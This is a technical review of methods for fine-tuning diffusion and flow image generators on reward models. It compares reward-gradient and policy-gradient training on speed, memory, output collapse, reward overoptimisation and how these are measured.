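$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\prod_{l=1}^{i-1}(I-h_lJ_l)\Big]\,h_i\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_i)}{\partial\theta},\qquad J_l=\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_l)}{\partial x_l}.$$

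The product in square brackets describes how much a change made at step $i$ grows or shrinks by the time it reaches the finished image. For the first of 50 denoising steps, the product has 49 factors. If each factor stretched the gradient by 10%, the gradient would end up about 107 times as large, and if each shrank it by 10%, less than 1% would remain. In *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) name gradient growth and memory use as two well-known problems with reward gradients.

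### Fitting the chain into memory

Passing a gradient back through a network requires the network's internal values from the forward pass. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) estimates that ordinary training of Stable Diffusion takes about 20 GB of GPU memory for a single image, and that chaining 50 denoising steps would take about 1 TB. The paper's method, AlignProp, makes this feasible with two memory-saving techniques. DRaFT, the method in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023), uses the same two.

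LoRA reduces the number of trainable weights from 800 million to 800,000, which halves the memory AlignProp needs to about 500 GB. Gradient checkpointing reduces it further to 15 GB, which fits on one GPU. The computer stores only the compressed noisy image at the start of each denoising step, and recalculates the network's internal values when the gradient gets back to that step. Fifty of these images, at 16,384 numbers each, take up only about 3 MB. Checkpointing saves memory but doubles the processing in each training step, because of the recalculation.

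Checkpointing has not solved the memory problem for newer and larger generators. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) still describes the full chain's memory use as prohibitive at scale.

### Where each method cuts the gradient

Stopping the gradient partway through the denoising chain takes less computation than backpropagating through all of it. The code treats the noisy image at some step as a constant, so no gradient reaches the earlier steps. The main methods differ in where they stop the gradient.

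| Method | Denoising steps that the gradient reaches | Image that the reward model scores |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | One random step late in the chain | A prediction of the finished image from that step |
| DRaFT | All of them | The finished image |
| DRaFT-K | The last K | The finished image |
| DRaFT-LV | The last one, repeated with fresh noise | The finished image and slightly altered copies |
| AlignProp | The last K, with a new random K for each update | The finished image |

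ReFL, the oldest of these methods, comes from the *ImageReward* paper. Xu and colleagues ran 40 denoising steps and scored the model's predictions of the finished image at various points. Predictions from the first 15 steps all scored badly, but after 30 steps the scores separated good images from bad ones. ReFL therefore picks a random step from the last ten, scores the prediction there and updates the model using the gradient through that step alone.

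DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") computes several reward gradients from each generated image. It adds a little noise to the finished image, removes the noise with the last denoising step, and adds the reward gradient of the result to the update. With two such copies per image, Clark and colleagues found that the model learned about twice as fast per training step as with DRaFT-1, for about 10% more computation. Each image then needs three reward queries instead of one, so DRaFT-LV is not more efficient per query. It is still worthwhile when a reward query takes much less computation than 50 denoising steps.

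### The speed results of 2023

Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the LAION aesthetic score, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. DRaFT's efficient variants learned more than 200 times faster. If that ratio refers to reward queries, they matched DDPO's score with fewer than 250 images, or about 60 updates at their batch size of four. The DDPO figure came from a new run by DDPO's developers, whose original implementation of the aesthetic reward had a bug.

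Prabhudesai and colleagues found AlignProp 25 times more data-efficient than DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With HPSv2 as the reward and four A100 GPUs, AlignProp reached a score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. After 100 epochs, AlignProp had reached 3.30 and DDPO 2.87. The pretrained model already scored 2.74 on the training prompts, so the rise to 2.8 was only about a tenth of AlignProp's total gain. On animals absent from training, AlignProp averaged 8.71 on the aesthetic score and DDPO 6.82.

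These ratios compare reward gradients with a 2023 policy-gradient method, and policy-gradient methods have since become much faster. In a more recent comparison, *LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev for 300 iterations on HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2. ReFL raised the score from 0.308 to 0.385, while MixGRPO, a policy-gradient method, reached 0.369 in the same number of iterations. This is only rough evidence that reward gradients still learn faster, because MixGRPO was also optimising two other rewards and an iteration can involve different amounts of work in the two methods.

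### Collapse

In the animal experiment, DRaFT's images improved at first and then became nearly identical. AlignProp collapsed even sooner when its gradient passed through the full denoising chain. Within two epochs, the model generated the same image for every prompt.

The objective partly causes the collapse. It has no term for variety, and the aesthetic score ignores the prompt, so a generator that drew the same highest-scoring picture for every animal would maximise it. This is also true for DDPO, so some of the difference between the two families may be that reward gradients reach the collapsed solution sooner.

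Other rewards failed in other ways. When Clark and colleagues rewarded images that are hard to compress, the generator filled its images with fine texture and drew an octopus with more than eight arms. Training on CLIP's score for how well an image matches its prompt raised the score, but the pictures got worse. A model trained on human preferences learned to add detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

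Clark and colleagues tried two ways of preserving variety, and neither worked well. They randomly switched off parts of the aesthetic model during training, but the images collapsed even with 95% switched off. They also added a reward for differences between images in the same batch, which increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and made the images overly stylised.

### Scaling back, stopping early and penalising

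Clark and colleagues' more successful remedy is to undo part of the training. They replace the LoRA model's weights $W+BA$ with $W+\alpha BA$, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which gives a model partway between the pretrained and fine-tuned ones. This takes no further training, so a user can try several values of $\alpha$ on the same finished model. For their large run on a mixture of three rewards, they used $\alpha=0.75$.

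LoRA scaling was compared with early stopping and a KL penalty by training on HPSv2 and using PickScore as a held-out reward. LoRA scaling gave the best combination of the two scores. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the KL penalty, which was calculated only at the last denoising step. The two rewards may also share weaknesses, because both are fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP network. Still, LoRA scaling has a clear practical advantage because it can be adjusted after training, while each strength of the KL penalty needs its own training run.

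Xu and colleagues added a different safeguard to ReFL to prevent rapid overfitting. Between reward updates, they train the model on ordinary captioned images with the pretraining loss.

Another common method is to stop rewarding an image once its score is high enough. Liang and colleagues minimise $\max(0,\lambda-r)$, which has no gradient when the reward $r$ exceeds the threshold $\lambda$. They describe this as protection against reward hacking, but they set $\lambda$ to 0.55 and their best model averaged a reward of only 0.41, so for most images minimising the loss was probably the same as maximising the reward.

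### How far back the gradient should go

AlignProp uses random truncation to counter collapse. For each update, it draws $K$ uniformly between 0 and 50 and passes the gradient through only the last $K$ steps. Prabhudesai and colleagues argue that a small fixed $K$ biases training towards late steps, which control fine detail, and neglects early steps, which control what the picture shows. Clark and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Both groups trained on HPSv2 and then measured it, and the table shows their results on the same scale.

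| Steps that the gradient reaches | DRaFT | AlignProp |
|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 0.347 | 0.291 |
| Last 5 | 0.350 | – |
| Last 10 | 0.343 | 0.314 |
| Last 30 | 0.312 | – |
| All 50 | 0.303 | – |
| Random, 0 to 50 | – | 0.330 |

The columns come from runs with different prompts and training lengths, so comparisons are mainly useful within a column. DRaFT does best with a short chain, and AlignProp improves as the chain gets longer.

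Clark and colleagues attributed DRaFT's result to exploding gradients. The gradient grew with $K$, and beyond 30 steps its direction was almost unrelated to that of the gradient from the last step alone. Capping the gradient's size helped the 50-step version considerably but did not close the gap, and it made almost no difference to the one-step version.

AlignProp's random truncation may work partly because it limits the same problem. The last denoising step contributes to nearly every update and the first to only about one in fifty, so the longest and least stable products seldom enter the gradient. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that random truncation can remove the bias of a fixed cut. But this requires giving extra weight to rarely included steps, which AlignProp doesn't do. Its updates therefore still favour late steps, though less than with a small fixed $K$.

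Later results tend to favour a short chain of steps over a single step. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), which fine-tunes video generators, reports an overall score of 53.16 with one step, 54.36 with two, 55.05 with three and 55.38 with four. Peak memory rose from 56 to 75 GB, and the gain from the fourth step was about as large as the variation between runs. DRaFT also improved slightly from one step to five.

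Training on the gradient from only the last denoising step can still change the whole image, because the generator uses the same weights at every step. Clark and colleagues found that DRaFT-1's LoRA weights barely changed the images when active for only the last few steps, and had to be active for at least 10 to 20. But this gradient contains no direct information about how the early steps affected the score. Liang and colleagues found that images from ReFL and DRaFT-LV kept roughly the same layout as the pretrained model's images.

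LeapAlign uses a shortcut to carry the gradient to the early generation steps. It generates an image in the normal way, picks two random points along the chain of steps, and jumps from the first to the second and from there to the finished image, using one network evaluation per jump. The gradient passes through these two evaluations instead of the whole chain, and the method shrinks the part of the gradient that passes through both to 30% of its size. On FLUX, with HPSv2.1 as the reward, LeapAlign raised accuracy on GenEval's position prompts from 19.5% to 30.3%.

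Wang, Niu and colleagues refined the shortcut and tested seven reward-gradient methods on three generators. After 250 or 300 iterations of 64 images each, every method had raised the average score on every held-out reward they checked. Reward gradients therefore do not immediately lower held-out scores, at least on current generators and in runs of fewer than 20,000 images, although average scores can hide a loss of variety. Single-step training is also still used. *CRAFT* (2026), for example, uses ReFL because it is stable and needs little memory.

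### Why gradients find a reward model's weak spots

Clark and colleagues trained an image generator using gradients from an imperfect reward. They asked it for a bear, a dog or a mouse, and rewarded it when an image classifier labelled the result "cat". The generator kept the shapes of the other animals mostly unchanged and covered them with cat-like textures instead of drawing cats, because this classifier relies heavily on texture.

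A reward model is a similar kind of network, and its score can be sensitive to details that people hardly notice. Suppose an image is a single number $x$, quality is also $x$, and the reward model has a tiny flaw:

$$r(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x).$$

Suppose the reward is $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, a straight line with a small ripple. The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, so a person comparing scores would hardly notice it. But the derivative is $1+10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between −9 and 11, so gradient ascent with small steps climbs to the top of the nearest ripple and stays there. If the sampler instead adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the ripples average out almost completely and the slope of the average reward is very close to 1. A real image has thousands of numbers, so small gains from ripples in many directions can add up.

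Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025), in *ReDiF*, make a similar argument for policy gradients. A reward-gradient method follows the reward model's exact gradient for each image, including directions that raise the score without improving the image. A policy-gradient method never calculates that gradient, and the sampler's noise smooths the reward. They also point out that the two methods estimate the same gradient on average if they use the same noisy sampler. The smoothing therefore comes from the noise, so a reward-gradient method with a noisy sampler would share it. The two methods would still differ in the variance of their estimates, as in the toy generator of the previous section.

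One experiment compared policy-gradient and reward-gradient training with the same reward, starting model and training budget. The task was to teach a fast generator to imitate a slower one, and the reward was the similarity of their images. Results were measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, so lower is better. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the policy-gradient method scored 27.4 and 26.4 on two versions of the reward, compared with 31.8 and 29.6 for the reward-gradient method. The policy-gradient method also scored better on a smaller generator, but by margins closer to the variation between runs.

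In this experiment, reward gradients were not a better choice than policy gradients at an equal budget. However, the reward-gradient version used a deterministic sampler and a shortened chain, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reward exploitation from the effects of those handicaps. The policy-gradient version also overoptimised its reward when trained for too long.

### Flattening the reward

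Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, start from the same idea and try to measure it. They treat reward hacking as a kind of adversarial attack, in which a small, carefully chosen change to an image fools a network. Their measure of sharpness is how far the score can fall when an image changes slightly:

$$S=\mathbb E\Big[r(x)-\min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho}r(x+\epsilon)\Big].$$

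Searching every nearby image would be impractical, so the method takes one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. For a small step, the score drops by roughly $\rho$ times the length of the reward gradient.

In one experiment, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on HPSv2 with DRaFT-K, and the sharpness of the reward was measured throughout. Held-out scores were lower where the reward was sharper, with a correlation of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. This suggests that sharpness causes overoptimisation but does not establish it. All the measurements come from points along training, so anything else that changed steadily would also correlate with the held-out scores.

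Their remedy, RSA-FT, trains on a pessimistic version of the reward. At each update it makes two small changes, each chosen to lower the score: $\delta$ to the generated image and $\varepsilon$ to the generator's weights. It then updates the original weights to raise

$$r\big(x_0(\theta+\varepsilon)+\delta\big).$$

An image keeps most of its score after such changes if it lies on a broad plateau of the reward, but scores badly if it lies on a narrow peak. The reward model needs no retraining, but each update takes extra gradient calculations to find the changes.

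The table shows scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the test prompts of the HPSv2 dataset. DRTune is a reward-gradient method that sends the gradient to several denoising steps but blocks it from passing between them. The training reward is HPSv2, whose scores are multiplied by 100 in the table. PickScore was not used in training.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | HPSv2.1 with RSA-FT | PickScore | PickScore with RSA-FT |
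|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 23.57 | – | 20.55 | – |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.92 |

AlignProp shows the clearest overoptimisation, with a higher HPSv2.1 score and a lower PickScore than the pretrained model. RSA-FT reverses the fall in PickScore, but it also raises the training reward in every row, by seven points for AlignProp. If RSA-FT worked only by preventing exploitation, the training reward would probably stay level or drop. Some of the benefit probably comes from more stable optimisation, which would help AlignProp most because its gradient chains are long. The gains are small for ReFL and DRTune, whose held-out scores had already improved without RSA-FT.

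On Stable Diffusion 3 the effect was also modest. ReFL and DRTune lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37 and 22.33 respectively, and RSA-FT raised both to 22.41. Participants in a 17-person study favoured RSA-FT's images, though Kim and Sim describe the study as too small for firm conclusions. None of these tests measures whether the generator still produces varied images for the same prompt, so they don't show whether flattening the reward prevents collapse.

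### Rewards without a gradient

These methods cannot train on rewards that lack a usable gradient, such as a count of detected giraffes or the size of a JPEG file.

Sometimes a smooth substitute can replace a non-differentiable reward. Clark and colleagues wrote a differentiable version of JPEG compression and rewarded images that changed little when compressed. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained a network to predict the compression reward. To remove books from pictures, they used an object detector's confidence that a book was present instead of its yes-or-no decision. These substitutes measure something slightly different from the original rule, and a learned substitute has the same weak spots as a learned reward model. When Clark and colleagues rewarded a detector's confidence in strawberries, the generator put more and more strawberries into each bowl of fruit.

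The need for a differentiable reward matters most for tasks such as counting and spelling. *LeapAlign* used GenEval's training prompts but had to train on HPSv2.1, because GenEval's rules have no gradient. FLUX's GenEval accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.74, a much smaller gain than *Flow-GRPO* achieved on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by training on the rules directly.

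## How the trade-off is measured, and whether it holds

Zhang and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning is less prone to overoptimisation than other ways of training on a reward, but less sample-efficient. The comparisons so far support the claim about efficiency, at least for 2023 methods. The claim about overoptimisation has weaker support. Zhang and colleagues state it in their introduction as background to a new method, and their experiments test it only indirectly.

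### Cross-reward generalisation

Their measure of overoptimisation, cross-reward generalisation, trains the generator on one reward and checks it with a second, held-out reward. At intervals during training, they score the generator's images with both and plot the held-out reward against the training reward. If both rewards keep rising, the images are improving by the held-out measure too. If the held-out reward flattens or falls while the training reward climbs, the generator is probably exploiting flaws in the training reward model.

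The horizontal axis shows training reward instead of time, so the plot compares methods at equal reward. A method that only learned faster would produce the same curve in less time. A lower curve means worse held-out scores for the same gain in training reward.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic score and checked the results with ImageReward. They also trained on HPSv2 and checked with PickScore, then swapped the two. AlignProp was the only reward-gradient method they tested. They also ran two versions of DDPO, a policy-gradient method. Both versions generate 256 images per epoch, but one makes 2 updates from them and the other makes 100.

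AlignProp and both versions of DDPO did worse on this measure than TDPO, the method the paper introduces. But the written results give no numbers for the curves and do not rank AlignProp against DDPO, the comparison needed to test the claim. The sample images do not show which of the two did better either. At an aesthetic score of about 7, AlignProp painted every animal in the same style, while DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, including behind a shark.

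The two versions of DDPO provide clearer evidence. The version with 100 updates per epoch learned more from the same number of reward queries, but it also overoptimised more. The trade-off between speed and overoptimisation therefore appears even within one policy-gradient method, with the same reward, sampler and number of images.

The faster version also used a different learning rate, so it is hard to tell which of its features caused the damage. The optimiser, AdamW, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every update, so 100 updates at 0.0001 can move a weight by about 0.01 per epoch, compared with 0.0006 for two updates at 0.0003. Each of the 100 updates is also noisier, because it averages only 128 single-step gradients instead of 6,400. Most of these updates use images generated by an earlier version of the model. The published settings list only one random seed, so the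 variation between runs is unknown.

### AlignProp's human study

Prabhudesai and colleagues had earlier asked people to compare the two families directly. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw images from AlignProp and another model for the same prompt. They chose the higher-quality image in one task and the image that better matched the text in the other. Each task had 500 responses, and the reward for fine-tuning was HPSv2.

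| AlignProp compared with | Chose AlignProp for fidelity | Chose AlignProp for match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 79.2% | 65.6% |
| ReFL | 71.2% | 65.0% |
| DDPO | 82.4% | 63.6% |

The workers preferred AlignProp, which uses reward gradients, to DDPO, which uses reinforcement learning, by 82.4% to 17.6% on fidelity and by 63.6% to 36.4% on match to the prompt. This suggests that reward gradients did not damage the images more than reinforcement learning did.

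The result is less surprising given how little DDPO had learned. After 100 epochs, it had raised the HPSv2 score on unseen prompts from 2.86 to 2.93, while AlignProp had reached 3.32. The study does not specify which checkpoints the workers rated, but their answers suggest that DDPO's images were close to the pretrained model's. Under the preference model from the first section, the percentages imply that people would prefer the pretrained model to DDPO about 55% of the time for fidelity, and DDPO about 52% of the time for match to the prompt. Both figures are within sampling error of an even split.

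### Equal reward or equal training

The two studies can both be right if one compares methods after the same number of images and the other compares them at the same reward. Suppose a fast method gains 10 points of reward and 3 points of true quality from 1,000 images, while a slow one gains 2 points of reward and 1 point of quality. People who see both models will prefer the fast one. With many more images, the slow method might also gain 10 points of reward, along with 5 points of quality, which would make it better than the fast method at equal reward.

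Comparing methods after equal amounts of training can make a slow method look safe from overoptimisation because it has increased the reward less. *VARD* (Dai, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) collected published HPSv2 scores for models trained on a large set of prompts. DDPO averaged 0.247, below the pretrained model's 0.270, so it had no gain in reward that could have come from exploiting the reward model. ReFL reached 0.343 and DRaFT-1 reached 0.347.

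The same issue affects comparisons of safeguards. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty slowed reward growth, but that runs with and without the penalty showed similar overoptimisation at similar rewards.

The choice of reward probably also contributed to the disagreement. Prabhudesai and colleagues stopped training on the aesthetic score at the seventh epoch because images would otherwise stop matching their prompts. Dai and colleagues found that HPSv2 scores often fell as methods without a KL penalty overfitted other rewards, and that the drop was especially large with the aesthetic score. They attribute this to the aesthetic score not depending on the prompt and to the small set of animal names used for training. The human study used a reward that does depend on the prompt, with 2,400 training prompts. These differences cannot fully explain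 the disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues also trained on HPSv2, with 802 prompts.

### Two estimates of the same gradient

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that one kind of gradient is inherently safer. As Tighkhorshid and colleagues note, policy-gradient and reward-gradient methods have the same average gradient if they use the same noisy sampler. A single denoising step is enough to see why. Let the step produce $x=\mu_\theta+\sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. Then

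$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\mathbb E[r(x)]=\mathbb E\Big[r(x)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big]\frac{d\mu_\theta}{d\theta}=\mathbb E\big[r'(x)\big]\frac{d\mu_\theta}{d\theta}.$$

The middle expression is the policy-gradient estimate, which needs only the reward's value. The right-hand expression is the reward-gradient estimate, which needs the reward's derivative. They are equal by Stein's identity, $\mathbb E[f(\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon]=\mathbb E[f'(\varepsilon)]$, which follows from integration by parts. *Reward Score Matching* applies the same identity to a full chain of denoising steps.

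For the rippled reward from the previous section, $r(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$, with noise of standard deviation 0.01, the policy-gradient and reward-gradient estimates both average almost exactly 1, the slope of true quality, so neither method tends to climb the ripples. The policy-gradient estimate has the lower variance, about 2.5 with a suitable baseline, compared with 50 for the reward gradient, because the reward's derivative varies so widely.

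The order is usually reversed, as in the toy generator from the section on policy-gradient methods. The equality also requires a reward without jumps. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) studies the same two estimators for training controllers in simulators, and calls them zeroth-order and first-order. A follow-up, *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026), points out that the first-order estimate can be biased where the function jumps.

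If two methods use the same sampler and objective, any difference in overoptimisation must come from noise in the estimates, truncation of the chain, step size or how far the model moves from its starting point. In published comparisons, the sampler usually differs too. DDPO also rescales rewards for each prompt and clips its updates, which changes its objective.

Most practical reward-gradient methods do not estimate the full gradient. *Reward Score Matching* tests several gradient estimates on a two-dimensional problem with a known answer. Reward gradients based on a one-step prediction of the finished image were badly biased at the early, noisy steps. Policy-gradient estimates from complete images were unbiased but needed many more samples. Because of the bias, many reward-gradient methods put little weight on the early steps. It is plausible but untested that this leads them to raise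 the reward through texture and style.

### Which causes have been isolated

| Possible cause | Closest evidence | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler | AlignProp's HPSv2 score fell from 3.30 to 2.97 with a noisy sampler; DRaFT performed about equally with either kind | Both results concern the training reward, not overoptimisation |
| Truncation | AlignProp collapsed within two epochs when the gradient passed through all 50 steps | Longer chains can also produce much larger gradients |
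| Step size and number of updates | DDPO overoptimised more at 100 updates per epoch than at 2 | The learning rate and the noise per update changed as well |
| Distance travelled | *Reward Score Matching* plots reward against KL divergence | The plots compare methods within each family, not across families |
| Noise in the gradient estimate | None of these experiments varies it alone | – |

The most direct comparison of the two families is still the experiment by Tighkhorshid and colleagues in which a fast generator learned to imitate a slower one, but the sampler, the truncation and the noise in the estimates all differed at once.

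Some evidence suggests that faster learning does not always worsen overoptimisation. *Reward Score Matching* modifies TempFlow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method, by generating more images from the denoising steps where the gradient estimate is noisiest. The aesthetic score rose faster per GPU hour, while the reward at a given KL divergence stayed about the same. The faster DDPO of Zhang and colleagues took more and noisier steps from the same images, whereas this version used its computation to improve the gradient estimates. Reducing noise may therefore be a safer way to speed up learning than taking more steps, although the changes do not eliminate reward hacking, according to the paper.

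On this evidence, the trade-off that Zhang and colleagues describe reflects how the methods of 2023 behaved with their different samplers, step sizes and stopping points. There is little reason to think it is inherent to the two kinds of gradient.

### Units of sample efficiency

Measured sample efficiency depends on what researchers count. Each common unit leaves out some resource that training uses, and some rankings of methods change with the unit.

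| Unit | What it leaves out | A comparison that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward queries | The cost of generating images | DRaFT-LV needs about 1.5 times as many queries as DRaFT-1 for the same progress, but only a little over half the computation |
| Prompts or epochs | The number of images per prompt | LOOP with four images per prompt beats DDPO per epoch, after generating four times as many images |
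| Gradient updates | The number of images behind each update | The faster DDPO learns more per image, but makes 50 times as many updates |
| GPU hours | Differences in hardware and code, and often preparation | GDRO trains in fewer hours than Flow-GRPO but needs more images |

The DRaFT row shows how to choose a unit. For the same progress, DRaFT-LV needs one image and three reward queries, while DRaFT-1 needs two images and two queries. Write $c$ for the computation that DRaFT-1 spends per image, $1.1c$ for what DRaFT-LV spends, and $p$ for any additional price per query, such as a fee for an outside service. DRaFT-LV is cheaper when

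$$1.1c+3p<2c+2p,\qquad\text{that is, when } p<0.9c.$$

So DRaFT-LV would lose only if each query cost nearly as much as generating and training on a whole image.

A query count also leaves out what each query returns and how much computation it needs. In a reward-gradient method, each query returns a derivative for every pixel as well as a score, and it needs a backward pass through the reward model. Clark and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning discards useful information when these derivatives are available. A person or an outside scoring service, however, could supply the score but not the derivatives.

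Comparing methods by epochs can be equally misleading. Tighkhorshid and colleagues ran policy-gradient and reward-gradient training for the same number of epochs, with the same number of samples in each, and measured GPU time. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, policy-gradient training took 0.54 and 0.58 hours on two versions of the reward, and reward-gradient training took 0.68 and 0.72. Reward-gradient training is usually faster because it needs fewer images to reach a given reward, so most of its speed advantage disappears when both methods run for the same number of epochs.

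### Held-out rewards as evidence

A held-out reward is cheap and repeatable, but it is another imperfect model. To see what can go wrong, split each score into true quality $q$, an error $e$ that both reward models share, and an error of its own. When training changes the images, the held-out score changes by

$$\Delta r_{\text{held-out}}=\Delta q+\Delta e+\Delta b,$$

where $b$ is the held-out model's own error. If quality falls by 1 point and the shared error rises by 3, the held-out score goes up by 2 even though the images are worse.

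Two of the three comparisons by Zhang and colleagues pair HPSv2 with PickScore, which are likely to share errors because both use CLIP and learned from people's choices between images from diffusion models. The third comparison, between the aesthetic score and ImageReward, is more independent because the aesthetic score uses CLIP and ImageReward uses BLIP.

A falling held-out score is stronger evidence of a problem, but it can also be ambiguous. The aesthetic score favours artwork whatever the prompt, while ImageReward takes the prompt into account. A generator that produced good paintings when asked for photographs could raise its aesthetic score and lower its ImageReward score without exploiting a flaw in either network, though people who wanted photographs would still be worse off.

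It also matters which score is used for training and which for checking. *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) uses ImageReward to train generators that take two, four or eight denoising steps, then checks them with the aesthetic score. Both scores rose, which the paper interprets as minimal overoptimisation. But the aesthetic score doesn't measure whether images match their prompts, so this test could miss a common form of overoptimisation in which they stop matching.

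One alternative is to measure how much the images have changed. Dai and colleagues calculate FID between the pretrained and fine-tuned models' images for each prompt, then average over prompts. This avoids a second reward model, but a large distance is not always bad, since a generator that learns to draw four giraffes instead of three has to change its images.

Any held-out measure also loses its independence if researchers use it to decide when to stop training and then report it as the result. Tighkhorshid and colleagues found that their reward kept rising after image quality had levelled off, so they could not use the reward to decide when to stop. Instead, they chose the length of training using FID on a small set of images whose prompts they excluded from both training and the final evaluation.

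### Variety and human ratings

Average scores can hide collapse, so variety has to be measured separately. One measure is coverage, the share of real images that have a generated image close by. Tighkhorshid and colleagues compared a policy-gradient method with a reward-gradient method. Under their main reward, the policy-gradient method had higher coverage on both a small generator (0.80 against 0.68) and Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.68 against 0.63). This agrees with the claim that reinforcement learning is safer. However, the reward compared each image with a slower model's image from the same starting noise, so unlike the aesthetic score, it penalised collapse.

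Diversity alone is a poor target, since a generator that often ignores the prompt will also produce varied images. *iADD* (2026) therefore compares methods by their diversity at a reward of 0.38 and their reward at a diversity of 1.285. This keeps a slow method from ranking higher only because it preserved diversity by learning little.

Human ratings avoid the shared weaknesses of reward models, but what they can detect depends on the study's design. The workers in AlignProp's study judged images for one prompt at a time, so they could not easily notice if a model used the same style for every prompt. GDRO's small study came closer to a fair test because people compared two models at the same task reward, but neither model was trained with reward gradients. None of the human studies described so far compares a policy-gradient model with a reward-gradient model at the same training reward.

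## Rewarding and training individual denoising steps

DDPO gives all 50 denoising steps of an image the same reward, although some steps may have improved the image and others damaged it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this encourages overoptimisation, because it trains the generator on the score of the finished image without regard to how the image developed. Their method, temporal diffusion policy optimisation (TDPO), gives each step its own reward and updates the generator one step at a time. They expected this to speed up learning and reduce overoptimisation.

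### TDPO's critic

Reward models learn from finished pictures, so their scores for noisy ones mean little, and retraining them on noisy images would be expensive. TDPO instead trains a small extra network, the critic, alongside the generator. At each denoising step, the decoder turns the compressed noisy image $x_t$ into pixels, and the reward model's own encoder turns the pixels into a list of features. Five linear layers reduce the features to one number, $V_\phi(x_t,c)$. The step-level reward is the finished image's score minus this number:

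$$\mathcal T_t=r(x_0,c)-V_\phi(x_t,c).$$

The critic $V_\phi$, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a correction to the final reward, acts as a learned baseline, much like the one PPO normally uses. It is trained to minimise $(V_\phi(x_t,c)-r(x_0,c))^2$, so it learns to predict the final score from the noisy image. The step-level reward is the final score minus this prediction, which makes it an advantage.

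The generator then follows the gradient

$$\mathbb E\Big[\mathcal T_t\,\nabla_\theta\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}\Big],$$

where the ratio is the usual importance-sampling correction for images from an older model. The critic sees $x_t$ before the sampler draws $x_{t-1}$, so its prediction is a constant as far as this step is concerned. Its contribution to the gradient averages

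$$V_\phi(x_t,c)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{x_{t-1}}p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=V_\phi(x_t,c)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

If we ignore clipping, TDPO therefore optimises the same average reward as a method that uses the final score at every step. If TDPO overoptimises less, the cause is probably the noise or size of its updates.

The critic needs suitable features. When Zhang and colleagues trained with HPSv2 as the reward but gave the critic the aesthetic score's encoder, the reward rose much less.

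### Crediting the gain from each step

TDPO's step-level reward still mixes the effect of one step with the effects of all later ones. Two newer methods for flow models try to separate them. If $r_t$ is the score of the finished image that $x_t$ seems to be heading for, the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$ earns the gain

$$g_t=r_{t-1}-r_t.$$

*DenseGRPO* (2026) finds the predicted image by running the deterministic sampler from $x_t$ to the end. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (Savani, Kveton and colleagues, 2026) uses a prediction of the clean image at each step. The paper shows two images for the same prompt whose PickScores dipped at different points but both ended at about 0.90 on the paper's scale. Flow-GRPO would reward nearly all the steps alike, including the ones that caused the dips. Crediting steps for their gains in reward led to faster convergence and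 a higher final reward than Flow-GRPO.

To see how gains relate to TDPO's reward, suppose a finished image scores 6.5 and the scores predicted during denoising were 5.8, 6.2 and 6.6.

| Noisy image | Predicted final score | TDPO's step-level reward | Gain from here to the next row, or to the finished image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Middle | 6.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Late | 6.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

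Each TDPO reward is the sum of the gains in its row and every row below it. The early step therefore gets 0.7, even though later steps produced almost half of that total.

If $r_t$ were the true average final score of images that continue from $x_t$, the gain would be the exact advantage of the step, with less noise and no bias. The ReFL experiments showed that real predictions are less reliable, especially at the early steps. A reward model may give a blurry early prediction a higher score for a change that does not improve the finished image, and the step would still receive credit.

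Scoring each step takes more computation. A ten-step image takes about ten reward queries instead of one, and *DenseGRPO* also has to run the sampler onwards from each noisy image. A method can therefore converge in fewer training steps and still use more reward queries. TDPO needs only one final score per image, but its critic has to decode and encode 50 noisy images for each score.

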